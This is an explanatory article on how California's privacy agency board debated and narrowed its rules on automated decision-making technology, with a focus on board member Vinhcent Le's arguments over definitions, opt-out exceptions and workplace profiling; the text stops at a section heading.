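# Vinhcent Le's arguments for a broad definition of automated decision-making technology under the CCPA

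## The law, the drafts and Le's part in writing them

Vinhcent Le is a lawyer and technology policy advocate who sat on the five-member governing board (the Board) of the California Privacy Protection Agency from 2021 until early 2025. The Agency writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy statute, and the Board votes on them. While Le was a member, the Board worked on rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is, broadly, software that processes personal information to make a decision about someone or to help a person make one. An employer might use it to rank job applicants, or a lender to score borrowers. Le defended broad rules, but other Board members and business groups wanted narrower ones. After he left, the Board adopted rules that are narrower than the drafts he defended.

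Le came to the Board from the Greenlining Institute, a California advocacy organization concerned with the racial wealth gap. Governing's *Vinhcent Le*, a short biography, names him as co-author of the Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021), which has chapters on health care, employment, government programs, education, credit, housing and pricing. The Institute argues on its page for the report that algorithms "act as gatekeepers to economic opportunity" and recommends, among other remedies, more transparency and accountability. Most of the fields covered in the report also appear in the Agency's rules. The overlap shows that Le already cared about these fields, but it is weak evidence that he chose the Agency's list, because European and Colorado privacy law had already singled out decisions with serious effects on people.

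Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon appointed Le to the first Board. Le was then a technology equity attorney at Greenlining, according to the California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021), dated March 17, 2021. He had left the Board by May 1, 2025, when the roll call in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) listed five other members. One was Brandie Nonnecke, a University of California technology policy researcher who was also a Speaker's appointee, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. An undated International Association of Privacy Professionals profile, *Vinhcent Le*, lists Le as vice president of AI policy at TechEquity, another advocacy group. Consumer Watchdog, an ally that campaigns for stronger privacy law, has described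 him as the Board's most privacy-focused member, but the meeting transcripts are a better guide to what he argued.

### What the CCPA requires of the Agency

California's legislature passed the CCPA in 2018. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which amended the statute and created the Agency. The amended CCPA requires the Agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about a business's use of ADMT and to opt out of it. The statute expressly includes profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as work performance, health or behavior. The Agency must also write rules on risk assessments, in which a business weighs the benefits of using personal information against the risks to the people it describes. Businesses must submit these assessments to the Agency in some form, but the statute sets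 no fixed interval.

The statute contains little more than that on ADMT and does not define the term. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, called the provision "essentially a placeholder" until the Agency's rules gave it content. The Board therefore had to decide what counts as ADMT and which uses matter.

In December 2023, staff stressed that the mandate extends beyond fully automated processing, so it could cover a tool even if a person makes the final decision. The draft borrowed a phrase from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which concerns decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects. At the same meeting, Jennifer Urban, the Board's chair, observed that the CCPA contains no such limit (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting*, 2023).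 She also warned that European law prohibits processing by default, while California law allows it and gives people rights to opt out and to obtain information. The same words might therefore work differently in California.

These readings gave Le a legal basis for arguing for broad rules, but the Board did not have to adopt such rules, because the mandate also let the Agency choose a narrower definition.

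The CCPA also covers workers, because its term "consumer" means any California resident whose data a covered business holds, including employees, job applicants and independent contractors. Lydia de la Torre, the Board member who worked most closely with Le, pointed out that other states' privacy laws leave out employee data and communications between businesses. She said that no other US jurisdiction had required risk assessments for employment, and she took this as a reason to give businesses more time. For someone with Le's background, it was also an opportunity, because Greenlining had documented biased algorithms in hiring, among other fields.

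Small firms mostly fall outside the law. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business comes under the CCPA if it meets any one of three tests:

- annual gross revenue of roughly $28 million or more (the figure was $25 million in 2023)
- personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year
- more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Le relied on these limits when colleagues said that the draft rules would burden everyone.

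### How a draft becomes a rule

Le and de la Torre formed the subcommittee that prepared the new rules. De la Torre had taught privacy law at Santa Clara University and advised clients at a large law firm, and she knew the GDPR well. The other three members responded to what the subcommittee and staff presented. Urban is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had led the ballot campaigns behind the CCPA and Proposition 24, which gives his later complaints about overreach some weight. Jeffrey Worthe repeatedly asked what the rules would cost businesses.

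California's open-meeting law requires the Board to debate in public, so transcripts record members' arguments, but they don't include members' private comments to staff. Once the Board released a draft from the subcommittee, each member could send suggestions to staff individually. Kristen Anderson, a staff attorney, explained that for the cybersecurity audit rules, which were part of the same package, staff considered all the feedback and then wrote a text as their own recommendation. A phrase in a staff draft could therefore have come from any member or from none.

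The Board's next step was to authorize staff to prepare a formal package, with a statement of reasons and an economic assessment. In December 2023 Philip Laird, the Agency's general counsel, passed on a first estimate that 20,000 to 30,000 businesses had revenue of $25 million or more. Raising the threshold to $50 million would cut the number to between 10,000 and 20,000. Laird called the figures very preliminary. They included only businesses with a presence in California, although the law applies to anyone who does business there.

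The package then returned to the Board, which decided whether to open it to public comment for at least 45 days. If the Agency changed the text afterwards, it had to invite comment again. Once the Board adopted the final rules, they went to the Office of Administrative Law, the state body that reviews regulations. De la Torre told her colleagues that this office could object to language that was not specific enough, which helps to explain why the drafts rely on long lists of covered uses and decisions.

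Members also disagreed about how complete a draft should be before it went out. Because the Agency can amend its rules, Mactaggart wanted to start with fewer requirements and add more if they proved necessary. Urban preferred to start with a protective model and cut it back if businesses showed that it did not work. She said companies were already building these systems, and that privacy is easier to build in at the start than to add later.

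The table lists the main steps. Most of the dates come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's record of the rulemaking, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*.

| Date | Step | Le's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 to March 27, 2023 | Agency invites preliminary written comments | Board member |
| September 8, 2023 | Board discusses draft rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments | Subcommittee member |
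| December 8, 2023 | Board discusses a staff draft on ADMT and a revised subcommittee draft on risk assessments | Subcommittee member; defends the drafts |
| March 8, 2024 | Board meets again on the rules | Board member |
| May 2024 | Agency holds three public sessions on the drafts | Board member |
| July 2024 | Board returns to the package | Board member |
| November 22, 2024 | Formal comment period opens; the Agency later extends it and adds a hearing on February 19, 2025 | Board member when it opens |
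| May 1, 2025 | Board meets on narrowing the rules | No longer on the Board |
| May 9, 2025 | Agency publishes modified text and takes comments until June 2 | No longer on the Board |
| July 24, 2025 | Board adopts the rules unanimously | No longer on the Board |
| September 22, 2025 | Office of Administrative Law approves the rules | No longer on the Board |
| January 1, 2026 | Rules take effect | No longer on the Board |
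| January 1, 2027 | ADMT duties begin | No longer on the Board |

The Agency's record gives dates without vote counts, so it does not show how Le voted in 2024. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) lists him as present on March 8 of that year. Le had no vote on the narrower text of May 2025 or on its adoption, so the unanimous vote in July does not show whether he would have accepted the compromise.

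The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets out staggered deadlines for the rules. Risk assessment duties began on January 1, 2026, and businesses subject to them have until April 1, 2028 to send the Agency a summary and an attestation that they completed the assessments. Businesses that use ADMT to make significant decisions, on matters such as jobs, credit or health care, must comply with the ADMT requirements from January 1, 2027.

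In early December 2026 that date is less than a month away, and on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now also uses the name CalPrivacy, has meanwhile moved on to other subjects. Its *CalPrivacy Releases Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action for Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS)* (2026), published on December 4, opens formal comment on separate rules about browser and device settings that tell websites not to sell or share a person's data.

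### What Le wrote and what he defended

The December 2023 drafts were not simply Le's own proposals, although he was one of the subcommittee's two members. At the start of the meeting, de la Torre explained that the three texts before the Board had reached different stages. The cybersecurity text had passed from the subcommittee to staff. The risk assessment text was still the subcommittee's, and she and Le had revised it after hearing from the Board in September. The ADMT text, she said, was "not a subcommittee draft yet." It was a staff draft that the subcommittee had put forward to save time.

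Le therefore shares authorship of the risk assessment draft, though he and De la Torre did not agree on everything in it. The draft gave businesses 24 months to complete their first assessments of processing that was already under way. Le suggested 12, because the text had been public since September and the rules would not be final for some time. De la Torre argued that businesses could not sensibly start work on rules that might still change, and that including employment made the task unusually large. When the discussion turned to the deadline for first submissions to the Agency, Le asked Mactaggart and Worthe for their views. Both favored 24 months, though Worthe said he could accept 12. Urban concluded that the Board should leave the draft as it was, so Le's proposal failed.

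Le could also influence the drafts through other members, in ways the later text would not show. Mactaggart wanted to remove a sentence from the cybersecurity rules that mentioned psychological harm to consumers, because he thought a court might treat the requirement as compelled speech. Le replied that the sentence only asked businesses to consider whether a leak of the data they held could cause such harm. Urban sided with Le, partly because he had thought about the question a great deal, and the Board left the choice to staff.

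The disputed definition in the ADMT draft came from staff. Neelofer Shaikh, the attorney who presented it, said that staff had reviewed academic literature and proposals from legislators and civil society groups. She recommended keeping the wording largely intact for public comment and refining it after businesses had given technical advice. The draft was broad partly because staff expected to tighten it later, so the text alone does not show how broad a final rule Le wanted.

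De la Torre criticized that breadth. She read the definition aloud and said that under it, almost any use of technology to make decisions would trigger a risk assessment and possibly opt-out rights. She supported regulating systems that make important decisions about people, but doubted that the public worried about ordinary software. She suggested either tightening the definition or limiting the duties that followed from it. On the definition's breadth, she was closer to Mactaggart than to her partner on the subcommittee.

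Le took the other side, but he offered to narrow the wording on profiling in public places and said he would consider other ways to reduce the paperwork. He still held that a business that uses a system to make critical decisions about people must find out whether the system works, and that the draft already contained enough limits to avoid burdening other businesses.

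## Deciding which technology the rules cover

Mactaggart and de la Torre thought the definition of ADMT covered too much software, while Le worried that businesses could avoid it too easily. Both complaints concerned the few words in the definition that set how much a person must rely on a tool's output before the tool counts as ADMT. Those words changed as follows.

| Version | Operative words | When a tool counts as ADMT |
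|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | "facilitate" human decision-making | It makes or executes a decision, or helps a person make one |
| March 2024 draft | "substantially facilitate" human decision-making | It executes a decision, replaces a human decision-maker, or produces output that is a key factor in a person's decision |
| Final rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | The business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement |

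According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the December meeting, the wording at that time covered any "system, software or process" that handled personal information and used computation, as all or part of a system, to make or execute decisions or to facilitate human decisions. "Facilitate" sets no minimum, so a tool that contributed only slightly to a decision would still count.

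By March 2024 staff had added the word "substantially" and explained it. Anderson gave the example of a business where software scores a consumer and a human reviewer uses the score as a primary factor in a significant decision. Staff also listed tools that normally fall outside the definition, such as calculators and spreadsheets, but a business could not use them to get around the rules. If it used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to fire, the spreadsheet would count as ADMT.

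The final definition, in section 7001 of the CCPA regulations, depends on what the human reviewer does. Human involvement has three requirements:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyzes the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

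Even if a person approved the result, the tool counts as ADMT unless all three of these are present. When they are, it does not count, however much weight the reviewer gave the output.

### The loophole Le saw

Le was "a little unhappy" with some of the March changes, though he accepted them as a compromise. The California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript shows that he raised the phrase "substantially facilitate" first. He called it a potential loophole because companies could claim that their tools did not substantially facilitate anything. He suggested adding examples or a rule of thumb, such as treating it as a signal of substantial facilitation if about four-fifths of a business's decisions matched the tool's output. He offered this tentatively and did not want the problem to delay formal public comment.

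Several speakers from labor and consumer groups shared his worry. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that a company that decided its tool was not a key factor would not have to disclose it. Outsiders would not know the tool existed, so they could not challenge the company's judgment. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said researchers had found that similar drafting problems hampered compliance with New York City's law on bias in hiring tools.

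A speaker for the California Nurses Association explained why an employer's account of its own practice might be unreliable. She said hospitals and software developers often describe algorithms as merely advisory, but many nurses in the association's surveys risked discipline if they did not follow them. Time pressure and fear of liability also lead nurses to follow the algorithms. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center objected to the narrower wording because an algorithm that is only one of several factors in a decision can still discriminate.

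Le's number is easy to confuse with the four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law, which federal agencies set out in 1978. That rule compares selection rates between groups of applicants. If an employer selects 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Because that is below four-fifths, it is evidence that the selection procedure has an adverse effect on women. Le's rule of thumb compares a tool's output with a person's decisions, and a high figure would suggest only that the person relies on the tool. The figure doesn't measure bias, because a recruiter could follow a fair tool every time or often override a biased one.

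### A recruiter and 200 applicants

Suppose a tool scores 200 job applicants and recommends which to interview. The recruiter follows the recommendation in 170 cases, or 85%.

Under the December 2023 draft, the tool counts as ADMT because the scores help the recruiter decide, regardless of how often her decisions match them. Under the March 2024 draft, it counts if the score was a key factor in her decisions. Le's rule of thumb would set the threshold at 160 matching decisions, so 170 would suggest that the tool counts.

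Under the final rules, an investigator would need to know how the recruiter worked. The 30 cases in which she departed from the recommendation suggest that she had authority to do so, but they don't show that she analyzed the other 170 applications. The tool is ADMT if she rejected low scorers without opening their files, but not if she understood the scores and weighed each one against the rest of the application.

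The agreement rate can't show which of these happened, because a careful reviewer may agree with a good tool most of the time. Two decision-makers can also agree often by chance when both reject most applicants. If the tool recommends 10% of applicants and a recruiter who never sees its scores independently picks 10%, they will both select an applicant 1% of the time and both reject one 81% of the time. Their expected agreement rate is 82%, which is above Le's threshold even though the tool had no influence.

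The agreement rate can also be too low to reveal heavy reliance on a tool. If the tool recommends 50 of 200 applicants, a recruiter might open only those 50 applications and choose five. The tool alone eliminated the other 150 people, but the agreement rate is only 77.5% because the recruiter rejected 45 of the people it recommended.

These cases show that Le's idea would fail as a strict legal test, but he proposed it only as a signal. An investigator who saw a high rate could reasonably ask for better evidence, such as how long the recruiter spent on each file or what she decided when she had no score. The rule of thumb would also have given businesses a figure to measure, whereas they had to judge for themselves what counted as a "key factor".

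### The "all software" objection

Mactaggart had argued since December that the definition described nearly all software. One of his examples was an accounting program that reminds a business to pay its bills. He said the program helps the business make a decision, so the business might have to report whether it had evaluated the program for fairness. Shaikh answered that meeting the definition did not by itself trigger duties. The company also had to be a business under the CCPA and use the tool in one of the ways listed in the draft. Mactaggart's example is weak because a bill reminder makes no important decision about a consumer.

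In March, Mactaggart gave a better example. He said a credit report would count as ADMT because it is a key factor in a lender's decision on a loan. Shaikh replied that the CCPA exempts information subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports. That exemption would not apply to a score outside the federal law, which could still be a key factor even if a loan officer spent hours on the application. Mactaggart thought people's real concern was machines that decide without human input or review. He said he could not support a rule that covered everything and then relied on exceptions.

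Le conceded that the definition "could be read as broad" but argued that it was narrowed by the requirement that a business use the tool for a significant decision. Mactaggart replied that those decisions included housing, finance, education, employment and health care, which amounted to the whole economy. Le agreed, but said Californians needed stronger rights in these areas because of the state's racial wealth gap and possible bias. He also agreed that the draft might go too far in covering decisions about "access to" services, since that phrase could include whether a person sees an advertisement.

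Le's defense was incomplete because, as De la Torre pointed out, significant decisions were not the only trigger. The March draft also covered some profiling and the use of personal information to train certain systems, so the significant-decision condition did not limit every use of ADMT.

The transcript also attributes to Mactaggart a passage defending the draft on the grounds that its exceptions were as large as its opt-out right. The passage is probably Le's, since it continues his argument and contradicts what Mactaggart said before and after it.

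Spreadsheets showed how hard it was to exclude ordinary tools. De la Torre said she calculated her students' grades in a spreadsheet, weighting their work at 70% and participation at 30%. She wondered whether it was ADMT, since the formula determined whether a student got an A or a B. Urban thought de la Torre's grading standard determined the grade and the spreadsheet only did the arithmetic. Le, who had worked on similar lists of exceptions in legislation, said a business could build an entire machine learning system in Excel. If the rules exempted every spreadsheet, a company could avoid them by building its system in one instead of buying a system. He and de la Torre agreed that the example needed clearer wording.

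### Colorado and Europe as models

Mactaggart wanted California to follow existing law elsewhere. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. He acknowledged that businesses might exploit the word "solely" by adding a token human, and he thought Colorado's rule was better. He said Colorado lets consumers opt out of automated decisions unless a person reviews the matter and uses the software's output as an input. California's draft did the reverse, he said, because a person's reliance on the output created the opt-out right.

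Le thought California's draft and Colorado's rules were closer than that. California's draft let a business refuse an opt-out if it offered an appeal to a qualified person, and Colorado let a business refuse if a person took part in the decision. He described the main difference as "an appeal option versus just having a human in that process somewhere." Mactaggart objected that Colorado's rules did not cover a business with human decision-makers, whereas California's would cover it and it would then have to qualify for an exception. Le replied that Colorado's rules covered the business too, because it still had to give the consumer information even if it denied the opt-out.

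In Colorado, a person may consider an applicant's case before the decision. Under California's draft, the applicant might first receive an automated rejection. They could then supply missing information on appeal, but they would have to start the appeal themselves.

Staff added that the comparison changes for risk assessments. Shaikh read out a Colorado rule that requires businesses to assess certain risky profiling whether the processing is solely automated, "human reviewed" or "human involved." A person's participation could therefore defeat an opt-out in Colorado without removing the duty to assess the system, so Mactaggart's comparison was stronger for opt-outs than for risk assessments. De la Torre stressed that Colorado's statute limits this duty to profiling with a foreseeable risk of listed harms, such as unfair treatment or financial injury.

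Colorado's law could not settle every question, since it does not cover workers, and de la Torre doubted that it addressed the training of ADMT or profiling in public places. Shaikh noted that it regulates only profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant effects, a limit the CCPA lacks.

### De la Torre's alternative

De la Torre based her proposal on the practices that trouble people. In December she had supported a right to opt out of intrusive profiling and surveillance, and a right to human intervention. By contrast, De la Torre considered it merely efficient for a teacher to take attendance in the university's online system instead of on paper, even though that software may affect grades.

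She thought the staff draft reversed the burden of proof by creating a right so broad that a business had to show its use of technology fitted an exception. She preferred a narrower right with fewer exceptions, which would give the Agency more control over what it granted. She also wanted a plain name for the right. The CCPA's right to opt out of the "sale" of personal information had succeeded partly because people understood the word. If companies had to let customers opt out of "intrusive profiling," some might abandon the practice to avoid the label.

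When Shaikh gave the example of an employer that uses emotion recognition software in job interviews, de la Torre agreed that applicants should be able to refuse it. She then asked for an example that was not intrusive but still deserved an opt-out. Shaikh asked what "intrusive" meant. She later said that the statute does not define the word, and that a definition clear enough for California's rulemaking law would require the same line-drawing as the existing thresholds and exceptions.

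That answer shows that de la Torre's plan would not have avoided the drafting problem, but it does not address her point about the burden on the public. In March she warned that a broad definition would produce so many notices that they would become "wallpaper" and leave people no better informed. She compared them to product warnings that appear everywhere and that she no longer reads. Le was concerned instead that too few people would learn about a tool.

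### The dispute over authority

Business groups argued that the Agency had no power to write such broad rules. At the March 2024 meeting, Robbie Abelon, speaking for the California Asian Chamber of Commerce, said the detailed ADMT requirements went far beyond the mandate in Proposition 24. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said the draft had moved from privacy into regulating automated decisions generally. She cited requirements on model logic and fairness testing, and said the definition covered even simple algorithms and spreadsheet software.

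Mactaggart, a Board member, made a similar argument. The CCPA's risk assessments are meant for processing that presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security. He did not dispute that society should be fairer, but he thought Le's concerns about biased or inaccurate decisions were "very far" from privacy. He argued that automated processing might protect privacy better than a human reader would, and that consumers already had rights to see and correct the information a business held about them.

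Le answered that the use of his data to make a decision about him was itself a privacy harm. Urban gave this view some support, saying that personal information does nothing by itself and that the risk arises when someone uses it. But she called both members' positions reasonable.

De la Torre worried about how the rules would fare in court and wanted all five members to support them before a likely lawsuit. She gave special weight to Mactaggart's view of the law's scope because he had helped write it. Mactaggart said he did not think he was "that special," and Le said every member's vote was equal. Le then said, for the benefit of any future court, that he considered the draft within the statute. He added that many organizations that disagreed had a vested interest in doing so. Laird agreed with his assessment.

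Le had the better legal argument on opt-out and access rights, because the statute's mandate on both is broad. The objection is stronger for risk assessments, which the statute ties to significant risks to privacy or security. Whether an unfair hiring decision is such a risk depends on how broadly one understands privacy. The vested interest of the rules' opponents is irrelevant to that question.

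### From a broad draft to a narrow rule

Le also defended the breadth of the March draft as a way of getting better advice. He said he had asked industry for help drawing this line for three years but had rarely received proposed wording. When he did, companies suggested exempting a tool if a human was "meaningfully making this decision," or covering it only if it was a "controlling factor." He thought those phrases raised the same questions as the draft.

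Le wanted to publish broad rules and then cut them back. He argued that industry takes part in public comment more than other groups do, so it would point out every way the draft went too far. Groups that wanted stronger rules had fewer resources and might be unable to correct a draft that began too narrow. Starting broad would also keep the cost estimates from rising sharply later, since the agency would be cutting rules rather than adding them.

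Urban found this persuasive as a matter of process. She called the technology "devilishly difficult" to define and doubted the Board could find perfect wording without hearing from companies that used the technology. Worthe agreed that the members had argued long enough and needed outside opinions. Mactaggart thought the statute and foreign examples already gave them enough information, and he wanted to start over.

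Le moved to let staff prepare the package for formal rulemaking. He said comments with improved language "could definitely change my mind" and might bring him closer to Mactaggart. He had also warned that he might not vote for the rules if the scope changed.

The Board took up the package again in November 2024. By then Drew Liebert had joined and de la Torre had left. The legal blog Privacy World reports that the Board voted 4 to 1 to begin formal rulemaking. Miller (2024), in *California privacy regulator advances automated decision-making rules*, names Mactaggart as the only opponent. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) lists Le among the five members at the meeting, so he must have voted yes.

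The four members who voted for the draft were not necessarily content with its definition. Urban told critics that staff could revise the text during formal rulemaking, and Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reported that some members had signaled they wanted looser rules. Mactaggart still considered the draft too broad to work, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. The Agency also disclosed at that meeting that it faced a lawsuit for failing to issue rules on ADMT opt-outs, so it was under legal pressure to finish the rules as well as pressure to narrow them.

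The final definition is close to the first suggestion Le had heard from industry, because it exempts tools when a human meaningfully makes the decision. Its three requirements make that idea more specific and rule out reviewers who approve results without reading them. But the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet the requirements. If it decides they do, it owes applicants no notice under the ADMT rules, and they may never learn that it made a judgment they could question.

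## Deciding which uses bring notice, opt-out and access

The ADMT rules require nothing of a business until it uses ADMT in one of the listed ways. The business must then give the people concerned a pre-use notice, a right to opt out and a right of access, subject to exceptions. A shop could, for example, use software to sort customers' emails by topic without giving them a notice or an opt-out, because that use isn't listed. The final rules keep only part of the list that Le defended.

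| Use of ADMT | December 2023 draft | March 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on finance, housing, education, employment or health care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions on insurance, criminal justice or essential goods and services | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profiling of workers, job applicants or students | Yes | Only with systematic observation | No |
| Profiling in public places | Yes | Only with systematic observation | No |
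| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Option for the Board | Yes | No |

The December draft also had optional thresholds for profiling children under 16 and for training ADMT.

### Which decisions count as significant

The December draft described the decisions in the first two rows as having "legal or similarly significant effects," the European phrase that worried Urban. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, Le told her that the label was not "extremely necessary." He said California's list overlapped heavily with those of other jurisdictions but did not match them completely. The label was mainly meant to give this group of decisions a name that people could easily understand. By March staff had replaced it with "significant decision," and Le did not object.

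Members had more trouble with the list itself. De la Torre asked what an educational "opportunity" was, and whether the draft covered a company choosing between bids from contractors. Mactaggart asked about Uber giving a ride to one driver instead of another. Shaikh said "opportunity" referred to decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. In the March draft, employment decisions explicitly included hiring, assigning work, setting pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. Education decisions included admission, the award of credentials, suspension and expulsion.

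The final definition, which the news site PYMNTS quotes, covers only the "provision or denial" of services or opportunities in five fields. It no longer includes insurance, criminal justice, or essential goods and services, and it omits the words "access to," which Le had agreed might be too broad. He had not offered to drop any of the fields at either meeting.

Le said less about individual fields than his work at Greenlining might suggest. On credit, he said banks already assessed the risks of their systems, and that financial technology firms outside bank regulation should do the same so that everyone competed fairly. He admitted he did not know much about specific housing decisions. On education, he told de la Torre that grading students with a spreadsheet formula would probably not meet a threshold. On employment, he said a business must know whether a system that controls access to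 jobs or health care works. He also spoke of people "trying to move up the ladder" who felt such systems were biased against them.

### What a person receives, and when

Under the March draft, a business had to give people a notice before using the tool, and no exception removed this duty. The business had to state its specific purpose for using the tool, and a phrase such as "to improve our services" was too generic. It also had to explain how to opt out and request access, and say that it could not retaliate against people who used their rights. It could put further details behind a link, including the tool's logic, the main factors affecting its output, and the part that people would play in the decision. Staff removed a December requirement to say in the notice whether the business had evaluated the tool for validity, reliability and fairness.

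If the person then opts out before the business uses the tool on her, the business may not process her information with it. If she opts out later, the business must stop within 15 business days and tell its contractors to do the same. Worthe asked whether a business could turn away customers who opted out. Shaikh replied that the CCPA prohibits discrimination against people for using their rights. Gedye of Consumer Reports wanted the notice to explain what would happen after an opt-out, because a job applicant can't sensibly refuse résumé screening without knowing what the employer will do instead.

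A person who does not opt out can later request access. The business must tell her why it used the tool, what the output was, how it used that output and how the tool's logic applied to her. If the tool scores people, she gets her own score.

Because months can pass between the pre-use notice and a decision, the March draft required businesses to notify people again after certain bad outcomes, such as a dismissal, a pay cut or the refusal of a loan. Businesses had to tell them that ADMT had been used and that they could request access. Staff's list did not include rejection for a job. In December, Mactaggart had worried that a company with 10,000 résumés might have to write to 9,999 unsuccessful applicants and keep their data in case they asked why. His objection may explain the omission, but staff did not say so.

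The final rules keep the rights to notice, opt-out and access in sections 7220 to 7222, which the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* lists among the adopted provisions. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a business responding to an access request must explain the outcome and how it used the tool's output to reach it. The business must also explain any plans to use the same output for another significant decision about the person.

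### When a business can refuse an opt-out

The December draft let a business refuse an opt-out if it needed ADMT to provide something the person had requested and could show that it had no reasonable alternative. The draft presumed that an alternative existed if anyone in the same or a similar industry had ever managed without ADMT. Mactaggart thought this was a lot of work for no gain in privacy. He said that if a customer orders a car and the company needs software to send one, the company shouldn't have to prove that no other system could do it.

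In March, staff presented three exceptions, of which only the first was in the December draft:

- The business needs ADMT for security, fraud prevention or safety, and uses it only for that purpose.
- The business lets a person appeal a significant decision to a qualified human reviewer, who can consider new information and overturn the decision.
- The business has evaluated the tool to ensure that it works as intended and does not discriminate, and has put safeguards in place. This applies only to admission and hiring, assigning work and setting pay, and profiling at work or in education.

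None of these exceptions applied to behavioral advertising or training. Anderson said the third exception was for cases where the number of decisions might make an opt-out unworkable. For example, an employer might screen thousands of résumés for a job on the same day, or assign work to hundreds of people almost instantly.

Le raised his concern about the security exception during a discussion of a different rule. Mactaggart objected to wording that would let companies hold personal information to "prevent" or "investigate" security incidents, because they could use that wording to justify keeping data for a long time. Le agreed and pointed out that security was also an exception to the planned opt-out right. He did not want companies to "keep all the data they want" and claim they needed it to detect violations of their terms of service. He had no perfect fix, but he thought the Agency's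 auditor and enforcement staff should watch for abuse. Staff agreed to draft an example to clarify the wording.

He objected more strongly to the human appeal exception. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the March meeting, he thought the draft "went too far" because a business that offered an appeal no longer had to honor an opt-out. He seems to have wanted a plain opt-out, although the transcript is garbled at that point. An opt-out keeps the tool from using a person's data, whereas an appeal begins only after the decision has affected her. Le still accepted the draft as a compromise and told Mactaggart that the exception gave businesses a way to avoid honoring opt-outs.

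The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expected many businesses to want the human appeal exception, but warned that it applied only in limited cases. At the meeting, De la Torre counted only two opt-out situations in which a business could rely on it.

The new exceptions did not persuade the draft's critics. The Board voted 3 to 2 to advance it, according to the National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024). Before the vote, Mactaggart had said he would not support the draft, and de la Torre had said she was inclined not to.

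The final rules keep the human appeal exception. They also include an exception for admission, acceptance and hiring decisions, according to another summary in the National Law Review. The same summary lists a security exception, but a business should check section 7221 before relying on it.

### A remark that is probably Le's

In the March transcript, a speaker defending the exceptions said that they "swallow a lot of the opt-outs." The transcript names him as Mactaggart, probably by mistake. He said that anyone facing a decision about getting or losing a job should be able to appeal to a human, or at least be assessed with a tool that the business had tested. He expected businesses to add human reviewers, thought the rules should encourage this, and said the draft had "threaded that line pretty well."

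The surrounding exchange also suggests that Le was the speaker. Le had just asked Mactaggart for his thoughts on the human appeal exception, and the speaker ended by again asking for someone's thoughts. Urban then told Mactaggart that she was not as concerned as he was, which would be an odd reply if he had just praised the draft. When she returned to the question of when people get an opt-out, she called it Le's point. The Agency's recording of the meeting should settle who was speaking.

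The answer affects how much we can say Le was prepared to concede. The speaker accepted testing as an alternative to human review, even for a dismissal. The transcript does credit Le with saying that Californians deserved a risk assessment and "some form of opt out," even if that meant only human review of the decision. So he was willing to accept an appeal in place of a plain opt-out, but it is less certain that he would have accepted a tested tool in place of both.

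### Workers and their employers' software

In December 2023, the sharpest dispute about thresholds concerned profiling at work. Mactaggart wanted to remove that threshold because he feared employees could opt out of ordinary management. His examples included software that checks whether truck drivers have slept enough or whether bartenders are stealing. He said the draft would even cover a badge that records when someone arrives. He did not see why a call center worker who takes two calls an hour, when most take 27, should be able to opt out of the software that counts calls.

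Mactaggart did object to some monitoring. He thought that workers should know when an employer was watching them and that employers should not monitor them outside work or on their own phones. He called it intrusive for a company to look for employees with medical problems before choosing whom to lay off, or to track down union organizers. He suggested asking whether an employee would reasonably expect the monitoring.

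Shaikh answered that workers are less able to avoid profiling because leaving a job is much harder than leaving a website. She said the security exception would cover some of the monitoring employers needed, such as checking whether staff were trying to get around access controls, but that employees should be able to refuse a workplace wellness program that tracks their movements. Urban cited research by Professor Karen Levy on the intense surveillance of long-haul truck drivers. She said that much of the purpose of this surveillance was to make them drive faster, and that it did not clearly improve safety.

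De la Torre wanted the opt-out to cover only intrusive surveillance, and thought other state agencies should deal with hiring, promotion and dismissal decisions that did not involve it.

Le did not take a side in this exchange and spoke only about whether the subcommittee or staff should revise the draft next. Shaikh and Urban made the case for a worker's opt-out. The passage that the transcript credits to Mactaggart may be Le's, and if so, it contains his clearest statement about dismissals.

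The March draft addressed much of Mactaggart's objection. The threshold now required systematic observation, which staff defined as methodical and regular or continuous. An employer that had evaluated its monitoring software and added safeguards could also refuse opt-outs from the profiling. The call center could keep counting calls, but it would have to give workers a notice and answer their access requests.

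The final rules have no separate threshold for workplace profiling. An employer that only monitors its staff does not have to notify them under the ADMT rules, even though Mactaggart himself had said that workers should know. The duties in those rules apply if the employer uses ADMT to make a significant decision about its staff.

### Public places and advertising

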